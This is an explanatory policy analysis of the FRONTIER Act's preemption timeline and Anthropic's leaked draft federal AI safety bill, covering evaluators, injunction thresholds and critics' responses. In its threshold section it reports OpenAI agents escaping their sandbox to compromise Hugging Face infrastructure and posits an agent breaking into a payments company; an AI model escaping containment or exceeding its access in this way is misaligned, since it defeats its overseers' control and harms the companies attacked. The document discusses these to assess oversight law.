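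Timing makes that last condition important. The FRONTIER Act has no delay on preemption, but most of its own duties start later. If a future Congress passed the same text and it became law on July 1, 2027, the sequence could look like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | States lose the power to enforce the duties the act displaces |
| December 28, 2027 | Deadline for the federal incident-reporting channel, framework requirements and verifier licensing rules |
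| January 1, 2028 | Illinois's framework and audit duties would have begun |
| July 1, 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish federal frameworks and hire auditors |
| March 1, 2029 | Deadline for existing very large developers to hire a verifier, if the first suitable one gets its licence on March 1, 2028 |

California's framework duty could therefore end a full year before its federal replacement takes effect. For up to six months, developers might not have to report a stolen model to any government agency. Many would probably keep publishing frameworks, as they did before S.B. 53, but nobody could fine them for breaking one.

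The gap in verification could last much longer. Very large developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take a client. An administration that disliked the requirement could delay it by finding every applicant unqualified, and preemption would remain in force during the delay.

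## Anthropic's draft bill and its limits on blocking a release

Anthropic wrote a federal proposal that, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on private evaluators. The draft became public in October 2026. It would let a federal judge stop a dangerous model, but only under narrow conditions, and several AI safety advocates concluded that it would make such a model harder to stop than it is now.

### How the draft reached Congress

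The text grew out of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal the company published in June, just before the Commerce Department cut off access to two of Anthropic's models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. The framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could have acted against any model posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Fines would have depended on a company's worldwide revenue and risen with repeated violations.

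Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said federal policymakers then wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill. The company wrote one and gave it to a few congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico obtained the confidential draft and published a report about it on October 16, citing three anonymous people who knew of the effort. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies".

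Some critics objected to Anthropic's authorship of the bill as much as to its contents. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws and called the bill "a bad joke". Companies often give legislators draft text, and an office that asks for it learns what the company would accept. But busy staff may use that text as their starting point, so that everyone else has to argue for changes to it. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, made a similar complaint. He accepted that a draft bill need not contain everything its author wants, but thought this one was a bad template to offer Congress.

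### From an evaluator's finding to a court order

The process has six steps, as Bot Mutiny and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe it.

1. An evaluator registers with the Commerce Department. It needs no licence and can certify itself.
2. The evaluator periodically assesses the developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay for this, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.
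3. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
4. Commerce may petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. It has to make a detailed case of its own, separate from the evaluator's findings.
5. The judge decides every question "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.
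6. If Commerce persuades the judge, the judge can order the suspension.

The payment rule prevents a developer from offering a bonus for a good report but, as far as anyone has reported, not from switching evaluators after a bad one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, evaluators under Anthropic's bill would have no federal licence to lose if they were too lenient.

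The 72-hour deadline is also less strict than it sounds because it runs from the end of the assessment. If an evaluator discovered on January 10 that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, but didn't finish its assessment until March 1, it would have until March 4 to tell Commerce. Congress could fix this by starting the 72 hours when the evaluator first has good reason to believe the danger is real. It is not publicly known how often evaluations would happen or whether one would be required before a release.

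The draft would also require developers to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports on new frontier models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents. These duties would be familiar to developers in California, except that the incident reports would go to Commerce. Hashim, who otherwise criticised the draft harshly, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

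### The threshold and two test cases

Commerce could seek an order only if a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to Politico, the risk also had to come from the creation or release of a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls, or a cyberattack.

Cimino said the numbers in Anthropic's draft came directly from California law, and a House discussion draft from June used them too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In California, they mainly determine which risks a developer has to plan for and report. Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government may step in, and would also require the risk to be imminent. The House draft also covered weapons of mass destruction in general. If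 Politico's summary of the three causes is complete, Anthropic's draft would not let Commerce stop a model for helping with a nerve agent or a nuclear bomb.

Suppose a prompt circulating online gets a model to help people grow anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person. An evaluator confirms that the prompt works, and the FBI learns that a group has used it and plans to attack a railway carriage with 60 passengers the following week. This case just meets the threshold, because the attack is foreseeable and imminent, involves a biological weapon and threatens more than 50 people. If the carriage held only 50 people, Commerce would have to show that others were also at risk. If the FBI knew of no plot, Commerce would struggle to show that an attack was imminent, even though the model would be just as capable of helping with one.

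In July, according to LawAI, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A similar incident could fall just outside the threshold. Suppose another agent escapes, breaks into a payments company and begins to corrupt its records. Nobody is in physical danger, and experts agree that the damage could reach $900 million at most. The incident involves two of the three listed causes and is already under way, but Commerce could not get an order because the damage would fall $100 million short of the threshold.

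Politico noted that none of the incidents reported over the summer appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. That would not automatically rule out an order, because the test concerns what a model might do next. Commerce could argue that an agent that had broken into one company was about to break into a hospital network. The department would need evidence that such an attack was likely soon, which is hard to get when the system's own developer did not expect it to escape.

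The word "imminent" may therefore exclude more cases than the numbers do. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each month of escaping and doing $50 billion in damage. Its chance of doing so within a year is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%,

so the expected loss over the year is more than $5 billion. Yet a developer could truthfully tell the judge in any given month that nothing would probably happen. The June framework's phrase "significant risk" would have covered this model much more comfortably, which makes it hard to agree with the spokesperson that the bill simply represented the framework.

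Many smaller attacks could also fall outside the threshold. California counts only harm from a single incident. If Anthropic copied that condition along with the numbers, 40 unrelated ransomware attacks costing $50 million each, or $2 billion in total, would not count.

### Whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop

Critics mainly objected that Anthropic's draft would let a developer keep selling a model until Commerce had persuaded a judge, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the model first and justify the order afterwards. Mowshowitz argued that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government has to be able to take a model down before arguing its case. He pointed out that the government could already do this in practice, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 had shown, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with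 allies and trust in American technology. He wanted a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court.

Commerce might also have little evidence to show the judge. Mowshowitz noted that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen. If that evaluator was lenient, Commerce might not learn of a danger in time. Even if it did, it would still have to build a separate case about a model that the developer understood far better. The judge, who might have no background in virology or computer security, would then have to decide the scientific questions without deferring to anyone. CAISI's tests could help, but only for developers that had agreed to them.

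Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it directed the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. That omission may matter less than it seems, because a judge who had found an imminent risk to more than 50 people would be unlikely to ignore that risk, and federal judges ordinarily weigh the harm on both sides before granting an injunction. But a developer's lawyers would argue that Congress had mentioned only one side on purpose.

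The draft would also bar any other federal "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, Politico reported. Hashim wrote that it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk too. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. That seems right for state courts, but for the federal government it depends mostly on export controls.

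Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. His statement is compatible with the ban on other agencies, because Commerce runs the export controls it used in June and could describe them as limiting who may use a model rather than suspending it. If he is right, the critics' claim is too strong and the government would keep its fastest tool, but Anthropic would have little protection against Commerce using export controls as it did in June. If a court read the ban as covering export controls that in effect shut a model down, the critics would be right. Commerce would then have lost a power it could use in a day and would have to rely on a lawsuit it might lose.

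Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Politico described the June decision as the result of hurried phone calls between officials and company executives, and an administration could use the same power to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz took that danger seriously, particularly that officials would use threats to get their way, but thought Anthropic had put its business interests first.

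Hashim found the draft's rigidity just as troubling, because Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might become fully able to improve itself in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

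### Cimino's reply and the promised revision

Cimino answered the critics within days, in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted at length. He gave some ground on most points.

He said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to act quickly to block a model in an emergency, as they can when a workplace or a chemical poses an urgent danger. He defended a meaningful standard of proof because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses that power.

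The comparison with workplaces helps his critics. As Mowshowitz replied, federal workplace law lets the labor secretary ask a judge for a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The order can last up to five days, which gives the judge time to hear both sides while the danger is contained. A similar provision would address much of the complaint about delay and still leave the decision to a judge, but nobody has reported that Anthropic's draft contains one.

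Cimino said the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or limit the government's other tools, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the figures. Mowshowitz thought the figures had always been a compromise between people who worried about AI and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought the Hugging Face breach had strengthened the position of those who wanted lower thresholds, because they could now cite a real case instead of a hypothetical one.

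Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights, Stanciuc reported. Cimino said the company wanted any preemption to be "scalpel-like" and admitted that the wording was not precise enough. In his clearest promise, he said Anthropic would state more explicitly that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended including preemption at all by saying that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that did not limit regulation somewhere.

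He also cited the federal rules for high-risk medical devices as a precedent. Those rules barred the patient's negligence claims in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Cimino said Anthropic's draft preserved state liability law made by judges, so it should avoid that result, but this depends heavily on the exact wording.

Nobody had reported a revised text by December 8. In November, however, Anthropic's chief executive published a new outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic had already begun working with some voluntarily. They would be more likely than periodic visitors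 to notice a danger, but they might still depend on the company for their next contract.

The last two elements go well beyond the October draft. Cimino had said that Anthropic was still working out whether it could turn its newest ideas on pace into legislation. Those ideas came from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. But an outline is much easier to support than a bill, and the October draft shows how much a principle can be narrowed when lawyers turn it into legislation.

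On December 7, Amodei distanced himself from that draft. He said he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document with overly broad preemption language, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He also said the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally lobby on AI policy in the coming months. In October, Anthropic's spokesperson had told Politico that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. Congressional offices that still have the text cannot easily tell which parts the company now supports.

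### The draft and the Senate talks

Bot Mutiny noted that Politico did not name the lawmakers who received the draft or say whether anyone planned to introduce it. Cimino said only that the offices had been working on these issues. That description fits Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, but also Cantwell, Obernolte, Trahan and several others.

Anthropic's draft matches what the company reportedly wanted from the senators. It requires public transparency reports and lets Commerce seek injunctions only for imminent risks. According to Newsquawk, Anthropic had objected to an "ongoing" power in the Senate draft. Anthropic's draft may therefore have been a counter-offer, or simply another statement of the same views. Cruz's call in late September for "independent judges" also resembles the draft's reliance on a court, but a senator who distrusts regulators could easily have reached that position without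 Anthropic's help.

The leak could not have caused the talks to stall, because Everett and Gold reported the standstill more than two weeks before Politico published its story. The draft itself could have contributed if senators had it by then, and Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was offering it as late as September. But Cruz and Klobuchar did not publicly blame the company, and Thune had described a different obstacle, the Democrats' demand for mandatory testing.

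Newsquawk's summary is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the draft, because it attributes the delay of a nearly finished agreement to the company's objections. It does not explain how a company without a vote could delay three senators. They may have wanted the support of a leading developer with a reputation for caution. The reaction to the leak probably made that support less useful with Democrats, since the safety groups they listen to had just spent a weekend attacking Anthropic's bill.
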